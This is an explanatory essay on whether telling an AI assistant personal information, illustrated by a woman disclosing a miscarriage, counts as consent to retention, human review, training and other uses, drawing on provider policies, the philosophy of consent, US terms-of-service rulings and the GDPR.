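# Whether telling something to an AI assistant counts as consent to further uses of it

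## What happens to a conversation after it is sent?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer requests written in ordinary language. People use them for recipes and computer code, and for advice about illness, debt, bereavement and marriage. The companies that run them store many of these conversations and reserve the right to use them for purposes other than answering. Whether users have agreed to those other purposes is a question for the ethics of consent, data-protection law and product designers.

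Suppose a woman had a miscarriage three weeks ago and has had panic attacks since. Nobody at work knows. She explains this to an assistant, adds that her partner is not coping either, and asks for help with an email to her manager requesting two weeks' leave. Her message is a disclosure, which means telling an assistant something about oneself or someone else in order to get help with it. Writing the email is the primary use of what she disclosed. Anything else the company does with her words is a further use. Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, as when a patient agrees to surgery.

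Two studies examined what companies reserve the right to do with such a message. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five services for adult consumers (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek), using privacy policies, help pages and settings screens collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both studies rely on what the companies publish, so they establish what a provider may do with the woman's message but provide much less evidence of how often it does so.

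### The route of one message

The company's computers must process everything she typed, including names, to write the email, but no person has to read it. In an ordinary chat, the company then saves the exchange so that she can come back and revise the email later. This storage is arguably still part of the help, but it tends to continue after the help has ended. King and colleagues found that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and that all six developers appeared to hold some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

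Memory features store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. King and colleagues found memory on by default in ChatGPT and in Microsoft's Copilot. If the system records the miscarriage, it can mention it months later in an answer about holidays or exercise, where anyone looking at her screen could see it. The information can also reach outside search providers, because OpenAI allows ChatGPT to draw on memories when it writes queries for them.

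Providers also run automatic checks for misuse and danger. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that score conversations as they happen, and passes some of the results to staff. A message about panic attacks might be flagged, and she has no ready way to find out whether it was. According to Christakis, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years. It keeps the scores, which record that a classifier fired but not what she wrote, for up to seven years. It may also use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, even if the user has declined training.

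All five services in that comparison reserve the right to human review, in which staff or contractors read and rate conversations. Google's reviewers are employees and trained outside providers, as Notebookcheck reported, and Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before they see it. This protects her less than it would someone asking for a recipe, because an email to a manager normally has names in its greeting and signature. Google and Anthropic also run filters to remove identifying details, but a filter that catches names may leave a story that a colleague would recognise. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reading chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user. OpenAI's models also improve partly through this kind of work, according to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project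 Lily'* (Cox, 2026).

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using examples, which may include users' conversations. Companies train in periodic runs, separately from the live service, so the model does not pick up the woman's story and repeat it to the next user. The risk is that a model may memorise stretches of its training text and later reproduce them. Christakis cites an experiment in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. But their method often starts from a known passage of the book, and a stranger would not have the opening lines of her email, so the result is only weak evidence about private chats. A company cannot reliably reverse training, which sets it apart from other uses for the purposes of consent. Opting out keeps new conversations out of future training but does not remove what earlier ones contributed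 to existing models.

Profiling means inferring and recording traits of an identified person in order to treat that person differently. The person need not state the trait. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King describes a hypothetical scenario that she presents as realistic. Someone asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, the developer's system classes them as medically vulnerable, and they begin to see advertisements for medicines. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, though its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* rules out sharing conversations with advertisers.

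Outside firms also handle parts of the work, including hosting, analytics, customer support and safety audits. All five providers in Christakis's comparison promise in some form not to sell personal data, and under European law a vendor of this kind may act only on the provider's instructions. Christakis considers most of this sharing necessary and some of it protective, but objects that companies list "service providers" as recipients and often don't disclose which of them can read a conversation in plain text. Gemini also exchanges data with other Google products, such as Gmail and Maps, and Grok does so with the social network X. Litigants may also seek access to conversations. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the New York Times was demanding 20 million private ChatGPT conversations in November 2025.

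Research is the least visible use. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to do their own research on aggregated or de-identified user data. Outside researchers have also studied real conversations. Christakis cites a 2024 study of ChatGPT exchanges posted on a public sharing site, many of which contained health data and identifying details. The woman has posted nothing, so outside researchers would not find her email this way. The provider's own analysts might still study a version of it without her name.

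### Defaults and exceptions

Companies that train on consumer chats generally use an opt-out default, meaning they train on a user's chats unless the user turns this off. The table shows what Christakis recorded in February 2026.

| Service | Training by default | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Notice of human review | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Can open the whole conversation to training despite an opt-out | Mainly policy and help pages | About 30 days for temporary chats; no separate period for reviewed chats |
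| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Falls outside the protection of the "off" setting | Explicit warning in bold | 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Claude | On since September 2025 | Feedback kept for up to 5 years | Mainly help pages | 30 days with training off, up to 5 years with it on; deletion by the user overrides the longer period |
| Grok | On | Can open the conversation to training despite an opt-out | Help pages and policy | About 30 days for private chats; no separate period for reviewed chats |
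| DeepSeek | Unclear | Not described | No clear warning found | No clear period for reviewed chats |

Christakis concludes that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, and King and colleagues conclude the same of the six they studied. Both conclusions slightly overstate the evidence. DeepSeek's policy mentions training and a right to opt out, but Christakis could not find a clear explanation of the default or the opt-out setting. King and colleagues' table lists Amazon as "Not Specified" because its written policies don't address the subject. King and colleagues relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may review and retain interactions to improve its services, including AI models. The evidence is much stronger for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

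A user who has turned training off can still allow it by accident. Suppose the woman opts out, likes the draft and clicks the thumbs-up. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, including the part about the miscarriage. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the maker of Grok, on a help page rather than beside the opt-out. Google also makes an exception for feedback, although Christakis does not count it as overriding the opt-out.

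Christakis credits only Gemini with warning users in its interface about human review. Google asks users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The credit is a little generous, because the quoted passage is in the Gemini Privacy Hub, part of Google's help site, and someone who goes straight to the app could miss it. OpenAI makes a similar request in its FAQ, which users could also miss.

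Users give up more by opting out of training on some services than on others. ChatGPT users keep their history when they switch training off. Gemini users who switch off Keep Activity generally lose their saved chats, so the woman would have to choose between returning to her draft and keeping it out of training. Even with the setting off, Google may use her chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as letting users opt in to training, with five-year retention for those who do. Christakis describes a switch already set to "on", inside a notice that existing users had to accept by 28 September 2025. The two descriptions differ on whether doing nothing counted as consent.

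Later checks show no change in the defaults for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI revised its explanation on 13 March 2026 and still trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's announcement, last modified on 14 October 2026, still includes the five-year period. Google updated the Privacy Hub on 26 October. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), based on the anoni.net community's reading of Google's help pages on 8 November, reports that Keep Activity is on by default for adults with personal accounts. There is less evidence on Grok. In September, James (2026) listed it in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* among six assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses. The latest reading for DeepSeek is Christakis's own.

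### Judging a flow of information

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is one way to judge which of these uses would wrong the woman. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. The theory describes any flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, by consent or under legal compulsion). Here the woman is the sender and main subject, her partner is another subject, the company is the recipient, and the information concerns health and work. The transmission principle is in dispute. Changing one parameter can change whether a flow is appropriate. For example, the norms of medicine allow a doctor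 to tell a specialist about a patient's miscarriage to arrange treatment, but not to tell the patient's manager.

This theory is hard to apply to assistants because people have not settled which setting they belong to. A search engine also stores what people type and uses it to improve the product, and most users tolerate that. Christakis rejects the comparison because a search query reveals a topic, while a conversation can connect a medical fear to a family situation and a shortage of money. The woman's message combines details in this way. That is a good reason to want stricter norms than those for search, but it does not settle whether the right model is the consulting room, the diary or something new.

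Any further use of her message raises three separate questions about what she permitted, what is lawful, and what would be right without her permission. What she did and understood determines the scope of her consent, meaning the set of actions it permits. European data-protection law recognises grounds other than consent, commonly contract and legitimate interest, as King and colleagues note, so a company may in principle train lawfully on a message whose sender never agreed. Conversely, even if she agreed to let the company keep her words for ever, the same law would still require it to justify keeping them that long. If she had written that she meant to kill herself that night, many people would think it right for a reviewer who read the message to send help, even though this went beyond anything she had allowed. Training a commercial product on her email would need some other defence.

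## Can telling someone something also be an act of permission?

Consent removes a duty that someone else would otherwise have. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's consent lifts it for one operation. *Informational privacy and data protection* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) describes informed consent as a communicative transaction that people use to waive ethical and legal requirements in specific ways, and applies the idea to both medical treatment and intrusions on privacy. *The Scope of Consent* (Manson, 2018) explains that a person who consents keeps her rights but makes a limited exception to them for particular people and particular kinds of action, so consent to surgery on an ear does not permit surgery on a foot.

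This has two consequences for the woman who asked an assistant to help her write to her manager after a miscarriage. First, the company needs her consent to a further use of her words only if it has a duty to her not to use them in that way, because otherwise she has nothing to waive. Second, she cannot waive duties that the company owes to other people, including any it owes her partner. Manson notes that parents may permit treatment for their own children but not for anyone else's.

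Consent must meet certain conditions to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats "informed consent" as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. Capability varies with the decision. In Manson's example, a person with dementia may be competent to decide whether a neighbour can come in, but not whether to have major surgery. The woman is still capable of asking for an email despite her grief and panic attacks, but they are a reason not to read too much into her request because, as O'Neill pointed out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), patients in distress may go along with a proposal when they are too weary or unconfident to do otherwise.

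Information is the hardest condition for consent to meet here, even on an undemanding view of what it requires. Millum and Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to permit. Someone who types a request for help may not realise that she is permitting anything. Finding out how many users are in this position would take surveys.

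### What consent is

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, a communicative act or both, and their answers affect what it covers. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who tells a friend that he may stay in her summer house while she is away. Whether he may also bring his partner or his dog could depend on what the owner intended, what she conveyed, or what the friend had good reason to think she meant.

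Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent is a state of mind. The main argument for this view, given by Woodard, is that consent matters because it lets people control what others may do to them, and having to tell anyone would only make that control harder to exercise. On this view, if the woman was thinking about her manager and training never occurred to her, she did not permit training. If she privately thought the company was welcome to her words, she did permit it, although nobody at the company could have known. A company that accepted this view would still need outward evidence of what its users intend.

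Other philosophers compare consent to a promise or an order, which nobody can give just by thinking it. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, writes that for consent to change anything "a communicative act must have occurred". On this view, the woman gives no permission through private goodwill alone. Her permission depends on what her message conveyed, which was that she wanted an email.

Some versions of the communicative view also require the recipient to understand the consent. This requirement is hard to meet with AI services, because often no person reads the message or even the record of a click on "I agree". A defender of the view could argue that the company's procedures count as understanding, or could drop the requirement. According to Dougherty's commentary on his work, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros drops it and holds that an attempt to communicate is enough.

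The two views also differ on restrictions that people keep to themselves. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of all things Scottish, who agrees to a blood test without mentioning it. The clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The clinician has wronged the patient, though blamelessly, if consent is a state of mind, but not if it is a communicative act, because the patient could easily have spoken up. A company might say the same of a user who minded their conversations being used for training but never mentioned it. But the patient had to speak up because the phobia was so unusual, and it is not unusual to want to keep a miscarriage private.

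A hybrid account of consent requires both the attitude and the communication. Alexander and colleagues attribute this account to the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who defended the need for communication in a 2015 article. It is the hardest account for a company to satisfy, because neither unexpressed goodwill nor an accidental click is enough.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016) describes how Dougherty related this disagreement to the rules at some US colleges that require clear, affirmative consent to sex. These rules enforce what morality already requires if consent must be public, but demand more than morality does, as a precaution, if consent is a state of mind. The same reasoning applies to a rule that companies must ask before training on a user's chats.

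Dougherty (2021), in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, defends a different account. Consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will, and its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Suppose the owner of the summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the dog is a golden retriever, when it is actually a Labrador. Woodard, like Dougherty, concludes that she has permitted the Labrador, even if she privately intended to keep Labradors out. The friend must also consider evidence that he has a duty to gather, for instance by asking her. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

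This account gives a company little support for training on the woman's message. Her words show that she wants an email, a mistake about something so personal could hurt her, and the company could easily ask her. Dougherty counts conventions as evidence, so the company might reply that AI providers commonly train on chats. But evidence counts only if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation, and a practice that many users could learn about only from help pages is unlikely to meet that condition.

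Woodard objects that disputes will be hard to settle on this account because the parties will often disagree about what is reasonable. The objection is stronger for AI services. A software engineer who knows how the industry works might type the same message as the woman and might permit more by it, but the company could not tell the two messages apart.

### The permission inside a request

A company can make a better case from ordinary life, where people give permission all the time without saying so. A diner tells a waiter that she is allergic to nuts, and the waiter tells the kitchen. Asking her first would be absurd. He has permission on every account above, because she intends the kitchen to know, her words make this plain, and any sensible waiter would take them that way.

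Manson explains that so few words are enough because both people know how such exchanges usually work and expect anyone who wants something out of the ordinary to say so. A shopkeeper who hears "five red apples" does not ask whether the customer wants rotten ones, or pictures of apples. In the restaurant, the same principle means that a diner who wants to keep her allergy from the kitchen has to tell the waiter, and a waiter who wants to sell a list of allergic customers to a drug company has to tell the diner.

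The example suggests asking whether a use is needed for what the person requested, or is plainly part of it. The kitchen staff need to know about the nuts. They may not strictly need a written note on the order, but such notes are an ordinary part of serving food safely.

O'Neill's argument threatens even this modest test. She holds that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent does not automatically transfer to its implications, its consequences or its more specific aspects. She also warns that implied consent is "too capacious", because it may cover everything a person does not actively object to. Manson's essay contains an answer to the point about descriptions, which is that people can permit more than they knowingly agree to. A patient with no phobia permits the use of a Scottish syringe without thinking about where it came from, because no norm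 forbids using one. She does need to know that someone will puncture her skin, because doing that without her consent would wrong her.

This answer also shows that the test needs a limit. Suppose a company secretly employed people to write its assistant's replies. They would need to read the woman's message to write the email, but she would still have a grievance. A stranger reading about her miscarriage is more like the puncture than like the origin of the syringe. A use that would wrong her without her consent should pass the test only when the company can expect someone in her position to see that her request involves it. The table applies the test with this limit.

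| Use of the woman's message | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processing by the model, including on a hosting firm's computers | Passes | There can be no email without it |
| Saving the chat so that she can revise the draft | Passes | People often return to drafts, and she can see the chat in her history |
| Keeping it for years for the company's own purposes | Fails | She no longer needs it for the email |
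| Mentioning it in later chats through memory | Unclear | It depends on how much continuing help she wanted |
| Using details in a web search | Unclear | A question about leave rules may need a search, but seldom one that reveals her own story |
| Automatic safety checks | Unclear | Some protect her, while others protect the company or third parties |
| Human review | Fails | No person has to read the message, unless she asks staff to look into a fault |
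| Training | Fails | Her email would be just as good without it |
| Profiling and advertising | Fails | She asked for neither |
| Research | Fails | It answers somebody else's question |

It is unclear whether telling an assistant something permits it to remember, because requests differ. If the woman comes back next week for help with extending her leave, she may be glad not to explain everything again. But if the assistant mentions her miscarriage when she asks about holidays, that has no such connection with what she wanted. Another user might treat the assistant as an ongoing confidant and want it to remember, in which case her request is wider and permits more.

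The same distinction applies to safety checks. A check that detects suicidal messages and offers a crisis line resembles the care a good adviser would take, and is arguably part of the help. A check for users planning fraud does not help with the woman's email. The company may have good reasons to run it, but she has not given it permission to do so.

The best case for including training is that users ask for good help, and the help is good partly because the company trained on earlier conversations. But the woman would get the same email if the company deleted her message as soon as she had finished with it. The argument shows at most that it would be unfair for her to benefit from other people's conversations without contributing her own.

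Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains why unfairness of this kind does not amount to consent. John Locke claimed that anyone who travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. Simmons replies that travellers may owe something out of fairness or gratitude but have not consented, because consent must be intentional. He also distinguishes people who consented from people who would have consented if asked. So a poll in which most users said they would agree to training would not show that any of them had agreed.

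### Silence and the opt-out default

Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. In his example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members have consented and are now obliged to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent, and an opt-out default for training meets only some of them.

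It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this. Most defaults don't meet this condition. Unlike the board members, a new user who starts typing has not been asked a question. Anthropic's 2025 notice came closer, since existing users had to respond to it. But because the switch was already on, a hurried user could accept the notice without realising that it contained a choice.

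The person must have a reasonable amount of time to object and must know how to do so. A settings menu gives users more time to object than a board meeting would, but this helps only those who know the opt-out setting exists.

Silence can count as consent only if the deadline for objecting is obvious. Opt-out defaults do badly on this condition, because a user normally cannot tell when the company will train on a particular chat. Someone who finds the opt-out setting in June does not know whether it is too late to keep what she wrote in March out of training.

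Objecting must be reasonably easy. Simmons's example of a violation is a board that lets members object only by turning a perfect back handspring. Flicking a switch is much easier, so ChatGPT and Claude probably meet this condition, although the thumbs-up exception counts against ChatGPT.

For silence to count as consent, the consequences of objecting must not be extremely detrimental. Simmons has in mind things like dismissal and imprisonment. A board member who fears only that the chairman will not give him a lift to the station can still consent by silence. Opting out on Gemini usually means losing saved chats, which is a nuisance but closer in severity to losing the lift than to imprisonment.

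A typical default therefore does reasonably well on the ease and consequences of objecting, but badly on awareness and timing. Clearer notices could fix much of this. Simmons also counts silence as consent when the five conditions aren't met, if the person confirms that she meant it that way. A company that received such a confirmation would have express consent and no longer need to rely on silence.

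Carrying on after reading a notice is stronger evidence of consent than silence alone. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes an objection to the requirement that people intend to take on an obligation. Visitors to a park may read at the entrance that everyone who goes in must follow certain rules, and still intend only to enjoy the park. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person consents if she acts believing that her behaviour will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because she believes this, and that observers will understand it in this way. A user who reads that her chats will be used for training, and continues because she wants an email written, could consent on Raz's definition without wanting the training. A user who never saw the notice does not consent on Simmons' definition or Raz's, however the law treats her acceptance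 of the terms.

### Confiding as a way of imposing a duty

Telling someone a secret can also restrict what the listener may do. The waiter may tell the kitchen about the allergy, but he should not discuss the diner's medical history with the next table. *Privacy Law and Confidentiality* (Schneier, 2007) reproduces the abstract of an article in which the legal scholars Neil Richards and Daniel Solove argue that Anglo-American law already protected confidentiality well before 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis supposedly invented the right to privacy. A Cato Institute note on the same article describes confidentiality as sharing information subject to restrictions on further disclosure and use, often through implicit understandings. If the woman's message came with such an understanding, it permitted the email and ruled out most further uses.

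A company can reply that it never accepted a duty of confidence. Doctors accept one as part of their profession, and friends accept one when they agree to keep a secret, but a stranger on a train isn't obliged to keep a secret just because someone tells him one. The reply is strongest when the company has openly refused the duty, as Google does in its warning about reviewers. It is weaker when the company promotes its assistant as somewhere to take personal troubles and leaves the warning on a help page. If continuing to type can count as agreeing to training, continuing to invite confidences can count as accepting a duty to keep them. Whichever party departs from the usual understanding should say so.

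Even if the reply succeeds, it does not give the company permission. The woman may have a right to privacy that does not depend on the company's agreement, just as a householder's rights do not depend on whether burglars agree to them. In that case the company still needs her to waive the right, and her request does so only for the email and what plainly goes with it. If she has no such right, the company may not need her permission, but it should not say that she consented to its use of her message.

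## Does accepting the terms of service settle the matter?

The woman's request for an email did not permit training or human review, but the company can point out that she accepted its terms of service when she opened her account. Those terms came with a privacy policy that describes most of the uses in question.

Developers have a serious argument that accepting the terms settles the matter. They published their rules before the user started using the product, and she could have declined to use it or turned training off. The company has a record that she accepted, but it cannot know what she was thinking. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, as Cox notes, and no business could serve so many people if any of them could escape the terms by saying they had not read them. Banks depend on signatures in the same way, and a borrower who skimmed his mortgage still owes the money. The same documents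 also benefit users by holding the company to its retention limits and its promises not to sell personal data.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that she was free to refuse. All five services in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to human review, so moving to a competitor would not have protected her message from it. She could have gone without an assistant, but that is harder for someone who has told nobody at work than for someone who wants a recipe. Still, an offer with unwelcome conditions is not a threat, and most adults can turn it down.

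In August 2026, OpenAI argued in court that a ChatGPT user had consented to the data sharing she was suing over. Amargo Couture, a Californian who used ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026, alleges that the company passed her queries about health and money to Meta and Google through tracking code on its website. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* (2026), she alleges that the code sent conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers in real time. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that all her claims fail because the terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that third parties may receive their prompts. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026) describes an earlier motion, in which OpenAI argued that she accepted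 the policy when she created an account and entered prompts.

Couture rewrote her complaint between the two motions. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), the new version quotes OpenAI's publicity, including a January report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day. She alleges that OpenAI pushes people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. OpenAI answered that its policies make no exception for questions about health or budgeting. Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November.

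OpenAI is probably right that a policy covering all prompts covers prompts about health. But it told users that their prompts may go to "vendors and service providers", and few people reading that would think of Meta. On O'Neill's account, users who accept that description don't automatically agree to disclosure to Meta. Couture's allegation about the publicity also matters, because if a company invites people to treat its product like a doctor, they will read its vague phrases expecting it to handle their information as a doctor would.

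### What US courts require

A US court has to decide whether a user agreed to the terms before it can hold her to them. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes four kinds of online agreement that California courts distinguish.

| Kind of agreement | What the user does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Uses the site | Often only a link at the foot of the page |
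| Sign-in wrap | Signs up, or carries on, after a notice that this means accepting the terms | The notice, with a link to the terms |
| Clickwrap | Clicks "I agree" | The button, with a link to the terms |
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the agreement and then clicks | The full text |

Courts seldom enforce browsewrap and usually enforce clickwrap and scrollwrap. Sign-in wrap produces most of the disputes. A user who never saw the terms may still have to abide by them if the site gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" and she did something that unambiguously showed her assent. Courts judge the notice by the design of the page and the context of the transaction. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test to SimpliSafe, which sells home security equipment. It held that customers who bought from the website had not agreed to arbitration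 because the notice of the terms was not conspicuous enough.

Elon Musk's company xAI failed the same test that month. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, alleges that xAI disclosed his private Grok queries to third parties. The company asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to move the case to Texas, where its terms require users to sue. She refused on 13 August because neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave Skaggs adequate notice of those terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026).

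The sign-up screen was black, with a large white heading and four buttons for different ways to register. A line for people who already had an account appeared under the last button, followed by empty space and, at the very bottom, grey text about the terms. Freeman reasoned that a new user would probably stop reading at the line about existing accounts, since it did not apply to him. The chat screen carried the notice "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy" far below the box where users type. Its links were white and not underlined, and the words around them were light grey.

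xAI did win on context. Skaggs had opened an account although Grok does not require one, and had used it repeatedly for questions about his health, finances and investments. Freeman thought that such a user should expect a continuing relationship with terms attached, and she counted the sensitivity of his questions in xAI's favour. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, goes further and suggests that anyone who chooses to use Grok extensively does so at their own risk.

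Someone who types medical questions into an AI assistant probably expects the service to have terms, but likely ones that protect her. Expecting terms doesn't mean she expects them to let strangers read her questions. The case for a duty of confidence gets stronger as the subject gets more private.

In September, a federal judge in California dismissed a Meta user's proposed class action, which claimed that the company's messaging platforms secretly captured voiceprints (records of the features that make a voice recognisable). The judge found that the user had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up for an account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

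The two rulings are compatible because they concern different companies and different questions. Freeman decided only where a court would hear Skaggs's case, and his privacy claims are still undecided. In the Meta case, the agreement defeated the privacy claim itself. If a court accepts a sign-up screen as agreement, then, the user may lose without any finding that he knew about the practice he complains of.

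Judges sometimes separate agreement to a policy from agreement to everything done under it. In April, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed claims against Meta over data from food bank websites. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026) reports her view that people accept Meta's privacy policy by continuing to use Facebook and Instagram. She acknowledged that the plaintiffs might not have consented to the sharing of medical and financial data, though they still lost. In June, another judge in the same district let a claim proceed against Express Scripts, an online pharmacy. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) explains that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that the pharmacy's tracking code let Meta collect health information without consent.

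Small differences between screens can decide a case. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares three 2026 decisions. In one of them, *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, the court held some users to updated terms they had accepted on a clickwrap-style screen, but not another user, because he had seen only an earlier screen that lacked some of the notice. The fitness-booking company ClassPass lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2025 on whether users had agreed to its terms, then won before a different judge. In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, Goldman finds this outcome hard to explain.

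The woman's position could depend on details like these. ChatGPT's homepage carries a notice that people who send a message "agree to our Terms and have read our Privacy Policy". Frankfurt Kurnit doubts that this is enough, because a user can type and send a message without looking at the notice. The notice also treats users as agreeing to the terms but only as having read the privacy policy, which most people won't have done. OpenAI may have better evidence of agreement from users who opened accounts, as Couture did.

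Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, points out that xAI could have avoided the whole dispute with a mandatory checkbox. He is right about the contract, and a checkbox would also have made Skaggs more likely to notice that there were terms. But he would have learned nothing more from it about where his queries went. xAI would have had much stronger evidence that he agreed, even though he understood little more.

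### The European definition of consent

European law requires more when a company relies on consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. It must also keep a written request for consent distinct from other matters, use plain language, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A court deciding whether consent was freely given must consider whether the company made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service does not need.

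The woman's acceptance of the terms would fail most of this standard. One click covered payment, liability, training and human review together, so it was not specific. Training was not necessary for her email. Her message also concerned her health, and the GDPR generally requires explicit consent for health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the definition to a default setting in *Planet49* in 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place cookies on the visitor's device and track their browsing for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the visitor had made a decision or had not noticed the box. It added that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either. Entering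 a lottery, like asking for an email, is a request for a particular thing, and the court did not treat that request as permission for something else.

*Planet49* bears directly on Anthropic's 2025 notice, in which Christakis found the training switch already set to "on". A company that relied on consent from European users would find it hard to defend a switch like that, and one that relied on another legal ground should not say that its users agreed.

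A company can satisfy much of the European definition of consent with an empty box and a clear sentence, and a hurried user can tick the box without reading the sentence. The European rule makes people less likely to consent without thinking than a pre-ticked box does, but no rule about screen design can guarantee that they have thought about it.

A second judgment concerns what companies must tell people, whatever legal ground they use. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which its privacy notice had not mentioned. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people about recipients arises when an organisation collects their data. The court assessed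 that duty from the organisation's own position, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could have identified anybody. The court also held, in companies' favour, that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind it.

### Project Lily

A year after that judgment, leaked documents showed how human review works at OpenAI. Cox reported on 14 September 2026 that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors, under the name Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times, 2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, adds that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question. They mark it down for flattery, condescension, emojis, "AI-speak"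 and pretending to be human, for instance by claiming to know what an experience is like. Separate teams handle threats of harm and self-harm.

These aims are worthwhile. Excessive flattery is a serious fault in a chatbot that people consult about their troubles, and several lawsuits link it to suicides. A reviewer who reads the woman's conversation might make the chatbot's answer to the next bereaved user kinder, but nobody in the project is reading her message to help her.

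Reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI's documentation warns that this model can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Even a filter that removed every identifier would leave the woman's story in the text.

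Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Constantin reports that it sometimes shows what the user has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Tech Times also mentions hobbies and background details. The summary weakens the filter's protection, because a reviewer who could not recognise the user from one message may recognise them from ten facts. The reviewer may also learn things the user disclosed for other purposes in other conversations, perhaps more candidly than in this one.

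OpenAI had disclosed in its policy that a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers may see content for purposes that include improving models. When 404 Media, the outlet that published Cox's report, asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI did not answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is one person's impression, but that person reads what users write. Tech Times reports that users often ask the chatbot to keep a secret.

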